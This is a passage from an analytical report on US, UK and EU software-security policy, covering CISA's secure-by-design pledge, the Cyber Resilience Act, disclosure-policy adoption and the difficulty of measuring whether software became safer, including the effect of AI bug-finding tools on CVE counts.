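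SAFECode has an interest here, because a uniform standard suits mature companies that already meet it. But its reply is also an admission, because if those companies already did everything on the list, the rule did not change how they wrote software. This is to be expected, since NIST built the framework largely from existing industry guidance, including SAFECode's own, so the largest suppliers were attesting to practices they already followed.

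The rule could still have changed less mature suppliers. A small company that had never run a disclosure programme had to start one, submit a plan or risk losing its federal customers. Some probably did start one. Suppliers had over three years to prepare between the first memo and the withdrawal, so a few of those who "already" complied by 2026 may have done so because of the rule. The number of plans and extensions that agencies requested would have shown roughly how many suppliers started out below the minimum. Without that number, the rule probably mostly required what suppliers were already doing, with an effect of unknown size on small suppliers.

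Confirming existing practice has some value. An agency without software experts could learn that a supplier would put its claims in writing, and prosecutors could use the signed statement later. That value depends on agencies asking for the same thing, which they no longer have to do. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) described it as uncertain whether and how quickly agencies would develop their own processes, while Wiley Rein's lawyers expected many to keep using the form for a while. A proposed regulation that would add software security to federal purchasing rules was still open that month.

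### Microsoft, after a public scolding

The same May 2021 order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts who investigated major breaches. Its April 2024 report on Microsoft is the clearest case of public criticism of a single named company, whereas CISA's own alerts were mostly about types of flaw.

In the spring of 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen digital key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, to break into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft's systems used such keys to sign tokens, the electronic passes that prove a user has logged in, so the hackers could forge them. The State Department noticed the break-in only because it paid extra for detailed logs of who had opened which messages. The US Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate",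 blamed a series of avoidable errors, and wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for reform with dates. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

Three changes are usually credited to this episode. They differ a lot in how far an outsider can check them.

The expanded logs are the easiest change to verify, because any customer can look for them in its own account. In the months after the breach, under pressure from CISA and others, Microsoft agreed to give customers on its standard plans the kind of log that had exposed the hackers, which it had previously charged for. By February 2024 the government had announced that the expanded logs were available to every federal agency using the service. Microsoft made this change before the board reported, so the breach and the pressure behind the scenes deserve more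 credit than the published criticism.

Compulsory MFA for cloud administrators is also easy to confirm, because anyone with an administrator account can try to log in with only a password. Microsoft extended the requirement to more tools in the year after October 2024. It is hard to say what led Microsoft to require MFA, because Amazon made a similar change a few months earlier without a government panel criticising it, and both companies had signed the pledge.

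The Secure Future Initiative is by far the largest change and the hardest to check. Microsoft announced it in November 2023, three months after the government said the board would investigate. After the report was published, Microsoft expanded the programme to include the board's recommendations and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In April 2025 it said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work for 11 months. It counted five of the 28 objectives as nearly complete and reported significant progress on another 11.

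Microsoft set those objectives and assessed its own progress on them. The board was the obvious body to check those assessments, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every failing in the report when Congress questioned him in June 2024, but a hearing can't establish whether engineers have moved old keys into safer storage.

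Later attacks are weak evidence for or against a vendor's security programme. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix proved incomplete. This looks bad for a company that had promised to put security first, but the flaws were in the version that customers run on their own servers, and a programme can do a great deal of good and still miss some old code.

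Public criticism seems to have moved Microsoft to act, and faster than the pledge moved most of its signers. Microsoft was unusually vulnerable to criticism because the victims included senior officials, an official body had traced the failure to specific decisions, and the government was both the injured party and a very large customer. Few software makers will ever be in that position. The stolen key had nothing to do with memory safety, so the case gives no reason to think that criticism would make a company change its programming languages.

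### What CISA lost

By the time the attestation rule ended, CISA, which had led the campaign, was much smaller. Jack Cable, one of its three senior advisers on secure by design, left at the end of the Biden administration. In April 2025 the other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, took the new administration's offer of paid resignation. A person familiar with the project told Cybersecurity Dive that it could still succeed without Lord, "but the road will be much tougher". CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, said the agency's approach would "evolve" while its commitment to the principles stayed the same.

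Industry opposition had begun earlier. Cybersecurity Dive reported that executives had resisted CISA's first version of the pledge, which had firmer commitments, and that companies thought a young agency was trying to regulate them by other means. In March 2025 BSA, the main trade group for business software, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", but did not mention secure by design. Another person close to the project predicted that companies would push back if CISA promoted the pledge again, and that the agency might keep it in name but give it few resources.

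Axios reported in June 2025 that about 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's staff, had already left. Many of their jobs were unrelated to secure by design, so the total is weak evidence of how much that campaign lost. But the pledge and the roadmaps depended on a few people who telephoned companies, ran the monthly calls and publicised good work. Companies had no legal duty to act, so nothing kept the pressure up once those people had gone.

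### What survived

CISA kept giving this advice after Lord and Zabierek, who had written it, resigned. Its joint guide with the NSA to memory-safe languages came out two months later, and in August 2026 it again made the case for removing whole classes of vulnerability. In October 2026 it released a four-year strategy, "CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail". *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency, "still recovering from major workforce cuts", promised deeper partnerships and a more proactive defence.

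Buyers can also still use the questions that CISA wrote for them. In August 2024, CISA and the FBI published a guide for organisations that buy software, with questions to ask a supplier before signing a contract, such as how its customers log in, which kinds of flaw it has worked to eliminate and whether it provides security logs. A second guide, in January 2025, covered equipment for factories, power plants and other industrial sites. Any purchasing department can copy the questions into its own questionnaire, so the guides remain usable without government staff to support them.

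A questionnaire has the same weakness as the attestation, since the supplier describes itself. A large buyer can compensate by demanding evidence or writing the answers into the contract, so that a false answer is a breach. A school district or small clinic usually can't, because the supplier can sell to somebody else. Thousands of buyers asking similar questions might still raise *p*, but only if some of them reject suppliers that answer badly, and there appears to be no public data on how often that happens.

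Lord and Zabierek have carried on outside government, launching the Software Safety Institute on 9 November 2026. The nonprofit aims to measure the state of software security, change the incentives behind it and raise public expectations of software makers. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) blame an industry that rewards speed to market over customers' safety. They argue that AI tools are now exposing flaws that have been in shipped products for years, and that telling customers to install updates faster can't keep up.

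Their first two projects are modest. One is an audio documentary on why memory-safety bugs have lasted so long, released for the thirtieth anniversary of a famous hacker article on buffer overflows. The other, written with Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, is a response to NIST's questions about modernising its national vulnerability database. They argued that the database's main problem is that nobody is accountable for a record's quality when it is created, and that software makers should be.

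The institute has no purchasing power, can't require anyone to sign anything and is asking for donations. But unlike at CISA, a new administration can't dismiss its staff, and it can criticise a company without the company complaining of disguised regulation. If it finds the money, it could also take on the outside review of the pledge that Cable wanted in 2024, though two of the people who designed the pledge would then be judging the results.

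## Did binding law do what the pledges could not?

The pledge and the attestation rule both lost force when a new administration lost interest in them. Laws outside the US now cover several of the same practices, and ministers can't drop a law as easily as a pledge. The evidence suggests that these laws have changed practices at companies that would never have signed a pledge, but only where the changes cost little. None of the laws requires companies to use a particular programming language.

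### Default passwords

If every camera of one model ships with the password "admin", a stranger can log in to any that still has it, and attackers write programs that try such passwords on devices across the internet. CISA's pledge asked makers of enterprise software to use fewer of these shared default passwords. The UK banned them for consumer devices from 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. Each password must be unique to the device or chosen by its owner. According to ITPro's *What is the PSTI Act and what are its implications?*, makers also can't derive passwords from serial numbers, because people could then guess them.

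Britain had tried persuasion first. *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things rather than fundamental* (2021), a study of smart-home security, describes a voluntary code from 2018 that included the password rule. The government began consulting on binding rules in 2019. Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners told Computer Weekly that there had been "a market failure", since the average consumer doesn't know how to choose products by their security. In the first section's terms, *p* was close to zero.

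The law also requires makers to publish a way to report flaws and to state how long a product will get security updates. Makers attest to their own compliance, much as US government suppliers did, but retailers must check that a compliance statement exists (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *The UK PSTI Act Comes Into Effect*). The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it uses a risk-based approach and can take five kinds of enforcement action, including notices that set out what a company must do.

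Within days of the law taking effect, the testing company SafeShark examined 124 products and judged that 92 (74 percent) did not comply, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). Only 41 percent of the makers' websites explained how to report a flaw, and about a quarter of product websites gave the date when updates would end. SafeShark has a commercial interest in alarming makers, and these particular failures concern missing web pages, which are not evidence about passwords. The UK Government's *Cyber Security of Consumer IoT* is no better as a baseline, because it summarises a survey of just 33 businesses that rated their own compliance.

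The best recent figure on passwords is more encouraging. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of the security advice consumers receive, cites a count of 270 home devices. Researchers obtained manuals for 170 of them, and 4.7 percent of those, about eight devices, had a documented default password. Some makers may ship default passwords without mentioning them in the manual. The low figure also can't show that the law worked, because there is no matching count from before the ban. Makers may have changed for other reasons, for instance because many devices now use an online account instead of a password stored on the device.

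All of these checks came from outside the regulator. Its own record of products tested, notices issued and fines imposed would be much better evidence.

### Disclosure policies

Both the British code of 2018 and the later law asked for a vulnerability disclosure policy, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. More than four years after the code, the IoT Security Foundation (2023), an industry body, reported that 27.1 percent of the consumer device makers it checked worldwide had a policy. It later changed its list of companies, so the series is not continuous. On the new list, the share with a policy rose by 11.6 points to 35.59 percent in the year the law took effect (IoT Security Foundation, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024*, 2024) and reached 40.53 percent a year later (IoT Security Foundation, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure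 Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, 2026).

Established makers improved more than this last average suggests. The latest list has 491 makers, about 199 of them with a policy, but only 16 of its 68 newcomers had one. The previous list had 458 makers, about 163 of them with a policy, and 35 of those 458 are not on the latest list. Among the 423 makers on both lists, the number with a policy rose from at most 163 to about 183, so at least 20 adopted one during the year.

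IoT Insider attributes many of the improvements to the British law and to preparation for EU rules. That is plausible, since the biggest rise came in the year the British law began. But the list is global, and some makers on it may not sell in Britain, so the remaining 59 percent are not necessarily all breaking British law.

In *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025) checked the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, in spring 2023 and again in January 2025. They looked on each company's website for a security.txt file, a standard text file that tells outsiders whom to contact about a security flaw, and searched the web for a vulnerability disclosure programme.

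| Companies out of 40 with | Spring 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A disclosure programme | 19 | 29 |
| A security.txt file | 10 | 35 |
| At least one of them | 20 (50%) | 37 (92.5%) |

Most of the growth was in security.txt files, which cost almost nothing. Of the 17 companies that had neither in 2023 and at least one by 2025, seven had put up only the file.

Two EU laws were approaching during this period. Member states were supposed to write NIS2, a directive on the security of important organisations, into national law by October 2024, but Germany had missed that deadline. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products, were almost three years away. Any effect of these laws would therefore mostly have come from companies preparing early.

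The study can't show that binding law caused the rise, because it has no comparison group of similar companies that expected no such law. The security.txt format only became a standard in 2022, so some growth was likely anyway. The researchers had also contacted all 40 companies in 2023 to ask about disclosure, which may have prompted a few of them to act.

Neef and colleagues asked the companies for their reasons, but only eight answered. Six mentioned better security as a benefit and two mentioned legal compliance. One company wrote that its "primary goal" was to comply with NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, and that it had put up a security.txt file while it built a full process. So the law mattered to at least one company, but that doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that writing EU rules into national law quickly "appears to be the most effective motivator". Running the same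 checks on 40 large companies in a country with no such law pending would be a much better test.

The practices of large companies are also a poor guide to those of small ones. The security firm UpGuard found that only 14 percent of phone makers gave people a basic way to report vulnerabilities, although the market leaders, which make most of the phones in use in the EU, all provided good ones.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

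The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) goes much further than the British law. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, whether sold to consumers or businesses in the EU. It exempts products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices and cars. The act covers online services only if a product needs them to work, so it leaves out much of the cloud software that CISA's pledge covered.

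Makers must assess the risks of each product and ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The table compares the pledge's seven goals with the two laws.

| Pledge goal | UK device law | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| More use of MFA | Not covered | Appropriate access controls, MFA not named |
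| Fewer default passwords | Banned | Secure default settings, passwords not named |
| Fewer flaws of at least one class | Not covered | Not covered |
| More patches installed | Maker must state how long updates will last | Free updates, installed automatically where applicable |
| Disclosure policy | Required | Required |
| Complete and prompt CVE records | Not covered | Maker must publish details of fixed flaws, CVEs not named |
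| Better evidence of break-ins | Not covered | Product must record security-related activity |

The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed in July 2026 that the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and the main duties from 11 December 2027. Makers must therefore already report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are using. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for an incident. The reporting duties cover products already on sale, but the main duties will apply to older products only if the maker substantially modifies them after the 2027 date.

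A company that breaks the main requirements can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €600 million, so a company with €10 billion could owe up to €250 million.

The act's security requirements mention neither programming languages nor memory safety. According to the preamble, lawmakers wanted them to be "technology-neutral". Makers must use "appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms", which would include defences such as sandboxing that also work for C and C++. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities doesn't cover undiscovered bugs. A company could start a new product in C++ in 2028 and still comply. Member states probably couldn't ban such products from sale, because the act bars them from adding their own security requirements on matters it covers. Public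 and private buyers may still set stricter requirements.

The act could still encourage memory safety indirectly by making bugs more expensive for the companies that write them. Suppose a maker finds 10 memory-safety bugs a year in a product, and each costs €20,000 to fix. Writing the product in Rust would prevent 80 percent of these bugs but cost an extra €500,000. With two years of support, the bugs would cost €400,000 and Rust would save only €320,000, so the maker would stay with C++. With five years of support, the bugs would cost €1 million and Rust would save €800,000, so switching would pay. These numbers are invented, but the same kind of saving led Google to change languages. The law raises *b*, the firm's own saving, without specifying a language.

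### Why law has stopped at the easy practices

Anyone can check a password rule by buying the device, and a maker can comply by printing a different password on each label. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) described an earlier Californian password rule as "fairly easy to implement". Australia began with the same kind of duty, requiring most consumer smart devices made since 4 March 2026 to have no universal default password, a published way to report flaws and a stated support period. Phones and computers are excluded, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices*. *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* (Pascoe, Cheung and Tjeuw, 2026) found that awareness of these rules was mixed.

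A regulator enforcing a rule that requires memory-safe languages would need access to source code. It would also have to decide how to treat old products, third-party libraries written in C and chips that Rust does not support. A company could technically comply by machine-translating its C into "unsafe" Rust.

Legislators chose cheap practices that were easy to check, so the results are weak evidence about a law requiring work that takes years. Nobody has observed the same firms under both approaches either, because the British law governs makers of consumer devices, which the US pledge left out. For memory safety, the closest thing to a rule that a regulator could check as easily as a contact page would be a legal duty to publish a dated roadmap. That would require companies to write a plan but wouldn't ensure that the plan was good.

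### The case for and against mandates

A law binds companies that would never volunteer. Because it imposes the same duty on competitors, a company loses less business by complying (*s* is smaller). A law also gives companies a reason to prepare before it takes effect.

The cost falls hardest on small firms, because much of it doesn't shrink with company size. One German company budgeted between €10,000 and €100,000 for its disclosure programme. A €50,000 programme would take 5 percent of the revenue of a firm with €1 million in sales, but a trivial share of a large company's. The EU has tried to reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and the Commission's non-binding guidance includes 67 worked examples. A very small firm could also start with a security.txt file.

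Open-source projects raised a similar worry, since volunteers can't hire compliance staff. The act exempts people who only contribute code to someone else's project, and open-source software that its makers don't earn money from. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes lighter duties for foundations and other bodies that support commercially used projects. They need a security policy, but regulators can't fine them. A company that builds open-source code into a product has to check it and report any flaws it finds to the maintainers. This puts most of the cost on firms with revenue, which seems right. The act could still cover some small projects, because charging more for technical support than it costs to provide can count as commercial activity.

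The best-supported objection to binding law is that it encourages box-ticking. Of the roughly 199 device makers with a disclosure policy, only 136 also stated when they would acknowledge and resolve a report. Even a government agency that is legally required to publish a policy can fail to run a working channel. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how a researcher found keys to CISA's own cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine of his emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a reporter called. In ITPro's *Practicality of UK government's cyber bill criticised by industry experts*, critics of the British bill objected that publicising flaws without forcing makers to fix them could help attackers. The EU law addresses this by also requiring makers to fix vulnerabilities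 "without delay".

Rules can also go out of date. If a 2022 law had required Rust, it might have discouraged work on memory tagging and Fil-C, which protect old C code without a rewrite. The EU avoided this by writing broad requirements and leaving the details to technical standards, which are easier to revise than a law. But companies have to wait for those standards. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* (2026) reported that the standards makers need to assess their own products were still unavailable after the reporting duties began. Without them, makers of some higher-risk products would have to pay for an outside assessment. Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* (2026), a sponsored article in the Czech press, noted that consultations on some draft standards would run past the EU's October target, and asked whether the December 2027 date would have to move.

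## Can anyone tell whether software became safer?

The pledge, the purchasing rule and the device laws were all meant to leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. A company can sign, attest or comply without achieving that, so judging the campaign requires some measure of how safe software is. Several public measures exist, but all can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with safety.

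### Counts, shares and starting points

The simplest measure is the number of CVEs, but a flaw gets a CVE only if somebody looks for it, finds it and reports it to an organisation that can assign one. Smartcard makers mostly report their flaws by other routes. In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues matched certified security products to the US national vulnerability database and found only two distinct flaws for all the certified smartcards. The low count probably reflects how the industry reports flaws more than how secure its cards are.

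Reporting habits can also change suddenly. In February 2024 the Linux kernel's developers began issuing their own CVEs, and they give one to almost any fix that might affect security. The kernel's count jumped, though its code had barely changed. Recent counts are also incomplete. In IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), Eylam Milner, whose company assigns CVEs, said that some flaws get a number almost immediately while others wait weeks or months.

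CVE submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). Software is unlikely to have become 3.6 times as dangerous in five years, so much of the rise probably comes from more people looking for vulnerabilities and reporting them.

Some companies publish a share instead, usually the percentage of their vulnerabilities that are memory-safety bugs. This helps a little, because searching harder tends to raise both the number of memory bugs found and the total. But if a company finds 130 vulnerabilities in a year and 100 are memory bugs, the share is 77 percent. If it buys a better scanner for web flaws the next year and finds 500 vulnerabilities, of which 100 are again memory bugs, the share drops to 20 percent. The company could truthfully report a large fall in the share even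 though its customers face as many memory bugs as before.

The share can also stay the same when software becomes safer. If the company halved all its bugs, leaving 50 memory bugs out of 65, the share would still be 77 percent. Google avoided this problem with Android by publishing the count as well as the share.

Industry-wide statistics have the same weakness. According to Help Net Security, Verizon found in its 2026 study of breaches that exploiting a vulnerability is now the most common way for attackers to get in. If the pledge's push for multi-factor authentication had worked perfectly, stolen passwords, another way in, would have become less useful, and vulnerabilities would have moved up the ranking even if attackers exploited no more of them than before.

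A company that reports on itself also chooses its starting point. Suppose a firm had 80 memory bugs in 2021, 120 in 2022, 90 in 2023, 70 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. It could accurately report a fall of 38 percent since 2022 or 6 percent since 2021, and a critic could just as accurately report a rise of 7 percent since 2024. Several signers of the pledge reported on periods that began well before they signed. CISA could have prevented this by naming a starting year in the pledge.

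### Where the 70 percent comes from

The campaign's most famous number, that about 70 percent of vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs, comes from a few companies that counted their own vulnerabilities. People often quote it without saying whose vulnerabilities it describes.

Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, presented the company's figure at a conference in Israel in February 2019. It had been about the same every year since 2006. The Chromium project published its own figure in 2020, based on 912 high-severity or critical bugs since 2015. The 2023 roadmap guide presents the two figures together.

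Microsoft's and Chromium's figures are close, although Microsoft's covers flaws of every severity and Chromium's covers only serious ones. Both come from software makers with very large amounts of C and C++ code, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the industry, and neither counts attacks.

### What attackers used

Counting attacks ought to be a better test, because it leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. CISA's KEV catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CISA added 187 entries in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). Additions rose 32 percent from 2024 to 2025, and the whole list grew 20 percent in 2025, to 1,484 entries.

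This looks bad for a campaign in its third year, but much of it concerns old software. Of the 245 flaws, 94 became public in 2024 or earlier, and the oldest was a Microsoft Office flaw from 2007. Code that a company wrote more carefully after signing the pledge in May 2024 would barely have reached customers by then.

The catalogue also contains only what CISA has confirmed. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a firm that keeps its own list, found evidence of attacks on 884 vulnerabilities in 2025. Both VulnCheck and Gale's employer have a commercial interest in concern about such gaps. Still, if CISA confirms only about a quarter of cases, the 60 additional entries in 2025 could reflect either more attacks or more confirmations.

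The number of new entries also depends on which products attackers choose to target. Cyble, a security firm, noticed that Adobe, Android, Ivanti, VMware and some others had fewer new entries in 2025 than in 2024, and suggested that their security had improved. That may be true, but attackers could also have found easier targets, or the vendors could have been lucky, since most vendors have few new entries each year. Conversely, if one firewall maker removes its buffer overflows, attackers may switch to a rival's product, and the total won't fall even though the first maker's customers are safer.

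The types of flaws are more informative than the total number. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list and a companion list of weakness types, ranks the weaknesses behind exploited flaws. Its *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) draws on 182 vulnerabilities from the catalogue for the year ending in June 2025. MITRE also ranks weaknesses among all reported CVEs, and it scores both lists the same way, by the number and severity of flaws.

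| Type of flaw | Exploited flaws | Rank among exploited flaws | Rank among all reported flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection (user input runs as an operating-system command) | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Use after free | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| SQL injection | Not given | Outside the top 10 | 2 |

Memory-safety bugs rank higher among exploited flaws than among reported ones, which supports the agencies' decision to concentrate on them. It also makes the list of reported flaws a poor substitute for the list of exploited ones, although CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) described the list of reported flaws as "the most critical weaknesses adversaries exploit".

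MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* warns that some attacks are harder to detect than others. In cross-site request forgery, for instance, an attacker tricks a logged-in user into sending a request that looks normal, so the victim's monitoring may miss it. Analysts may also label the same weakness differently, for example by filing a heap-based buffer overflow under the broader heading of out-of-bounds write. Over the year, out-of-bounds write fell from first place to third and heap-based overflow rose from eleventh to ninth. Some of that shift could have come from more precise labelling rather than a change in the attacks.

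The three memory-safety types in the exploited top ten account for 32 of its 104 flaws, or 31 percent. In these rankings, MITRE doesn't break down the other 78 of the 182 exploited flaws. If each flaw has one label, the memory-safety share of all 182 is between 18 percent and 60 percent, and the upper figure requires all 78 to be memory bugs. The often-cited 70 percent therefore doesn't fit this sample, though the share differs in other samples.

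| Who counted | What they counted | Memory-safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its own CVEs, 2006 to 2018 | About 70% |
| Chromium | Its own serious bugs since 2015 | About 70% |
| Google's Project Zero | 58 flaws exploited before the maker knew of them, 2021 | 67% |
| Janovsky and colleagues | Ten most common flaw types in certified security products | 49% |
| MITRE | Ten most common flaw types among exploited flaws, 2024 to 2025 | 31% |

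The most likely reason for the spread is that the sources cover different kinds of products. Project Zero's cases are mostly in browsers, phones and operating systems, where C and C++ dominate. The KEV catalogue also includes many routers, office servers and web-based control panels, where an attacker can often get in through a text field whose input is poorly checked.

### What CISA's 2026 review adds

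In August 2026, CISA published its own review of the data for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. It found that opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws caused most break-ins. According to Help Net Security, 41.5 percent of KEV entries belong to what MITRE calls "stubborn weaknesses", flaw types that have been on its list of the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. CISA also found that three of today's ten most common flaw types meet MITRE's 2007 definition of "unforgivable", meaning they are well-documented mistakes that have an obvious line of attack and are trivial to exploit.

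The two findings are easy to mix up. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) mistakenly applied the 41.5 percent figure to the "unforgivable" types, which would be a much more damning result.

The 41.5 percent figure is good evidence that a few familiar mistakes cause a lot of harm, so removing whole classes of flaw is a sensible strategy. It is weak evidence about progress, because MITRE picked the stubborn types for having stayed common. CISA had earlier compared MITRE's 2007 and 2023 lists to argue that the industry was moving too slowly. But because the list always has 25 entries, a type of flaw can stay on it for a decade while the number of such flaws falls, provided the others fall too.

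The catalogue is also cumulative, with entries going back to 2002, so its averages move slowly. It grew from 1,185 entries to 1,422 between the two years in the review. If 41.5 percent of the first 1,185 were stubborn types and none of the 237 new entries were, the share would still be about 35 percent, so even a year in which the industry stopped making these mistakes entirely would look like modest progress.

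Even the ranking of weakness types depends on who does it. According to Gale, CISA's ranking of the catalogue puts "improper input validation" first, while MITRE's top ten does not include it. The two rankings cover different periods, but the label is also very broad. A command injection is a failure to check input, so an analyst could file the same bug under either name. The pledge asked signers to record the type of mistake in every CVE, which would make these rankings more complete but only partly fix the inconsistency.

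CISA's announcement, which appears in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, described the review as a baseline from before AI tools for finding vulnerabilities became widespread, not as a verdict on its campaign. The data end in September 2025, so they should serve that purpose fairly well. A baseline for the campaign would have to come from before April 2023.

### How AI changed every count

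The Linux kernel is the clearest example. TechSpot (2026) reports about 500 CVEs for each release from version 6.9 to 6.19, then about 1,000 for 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2, most of them found by AI tools. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2, though both articles describe a chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer. *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) gives 1,500 for 7.2 but adds that the count was already nearing 2,000 by 1 September, so the figures may differ partly because the count was still rising.

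Many of the newly found bugs are in old code, so the kernel did not become three times as dangerous in a few releases. CVEs also come in bursts. *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Nurpmeso, 2026) quotes a count of 432 kernel CVEs published in about 31 hours in July, nearly as many as a whole release used to have.

Any comparison of CVE data from before and after 2026 mostly reflects the arrival of AI tools that find flaws. A C project that did everything CISA asked will probably show more CVEs in 2026 than in 2023. The share of CVEs from each type of flaw is no more reliable than the count, because it will shift towards the types the tools are good at finding. A company whose count stays flat may have better code, or may not have searched it with an AI model yet.

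In *Significant raise of reports* (2026), kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the Linux kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week. Over the following year that rose to about ten a week, and the extra reports were worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten a day, most of them correct. For the first time, different people now report the same bug almost daily.

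Those duplicates are a nuisance for maintainers, but they could make a better measure than the raw count. Biologists estimate how many fish a lake holds by marking one catch, releasing it and checking what share of the next catch is marked. The same method works on bugs. Suppose Team A finds 60 bugs in a program and Team B, working separately, finds 50, including 10 that Team A also found. Team A found a fifth of Team B's bugs, so it probably found about a fifth of all the bugs, which puts the total at about 300. If the teams find 60 and 50 bugs again in a later version, but 30 are the same, the total is about 100, a third of the earlier estimate, even though the raw counts haven't changed.

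The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. Two teams using the same AI model will tend to find the same easy bugs, which makes the estimated total too low. There also appears to be no published estimate of this kind for the kernel. But the method avoids the main fault of CVE counts in 2026, which is that they rise simply because people search harder.

Officials have mostly responded by paying less attention to totals. Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, reported that CISA would end its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September and wanted federal agencies to prioritise vulnerabilities by real risk. Participants in a July forum run by the CVE Program (2026) stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* that "most vulnerabilities can be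 safely ignored". If he is right, most of the vulnerabilities in a CVE total don't matter, and this was already true before AI arrived.

### Does outside certification do better?

Independent inspection might avoid these problems, because someone other than the maker inspects the product and everyone faces the same rules. Common Criteria, an international scheme, has worked this way since around 2000. The maker of a security product, such as a firewall or a chip, picks a set of requirements, usually from a template for that kind of product, and a laboratory checks the product against them. Higher levels of evaluation require more testing and documentation. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

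Janovsky and colleagues tested whether products certified to stricter requirements were safer. They collected 5,356 certificates and wrote software that linked the certified products to known vulnerabilities by comparing names and version numbers. When they checked a sample by hand, 89 percent of the links were right. They then compared the strictness of each requirement with the number and average severity of the CVEs a product had during the life of its certificate. They left out smartcards, whose makers rarely report CVEs.

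The study used a rank correlation, which is −1 if the stricter product always has the lower number and 0 if there is no relation. Seven of the nine groups of requirements were associated with fewer CVEs, but the correlations were never stronger than −0.08. Squaring a correlation shows roughly how much of the variation it accounts for, which here is less than 1 percent. The correlations with severity were stronger. Six of the nine groups were associated with milder flaws, at −0.24 to −0.35, which is up to about 12 percent of the variation. Requirements for vulnerability testing and for careful control of product versions were among the strongest.

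Products with stricter certification had very slightly fewer flaws, and noticeably milder ones, but this doesn't show that certification caused either difference. A company willing to pay for a strict evaluation may already build its products more carefully, or may sell simpler ones. The study also compares certified products only with one another, so it doesn't show whether a certificate is better than none. Certified products had much the same types of flaw as open-source projects, with buffer overflows the most common.

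The study also depends on flawed CVE data. Its software could link only 684 of the certificates, about 13 percent, to an entry in the vulnerability database, and it found known flaws in 362 products. That is 7 percent of all the certificates but 53 percent of the linked ones, and the true share could be anywhere in between.

The inspectors also have a conflict of interest, because the maker pays the laboratory, which gives it a reason to pass products that should fail. Much of the testing is confidential, so nobody else can repeat it. Makers can also limit what the evaluation covers to suit themselves. One network camera was certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network. Another maker took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require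 outside assessment for some higher-risk products, so it will have to deal with the same incentive.

### What an outsider can still check

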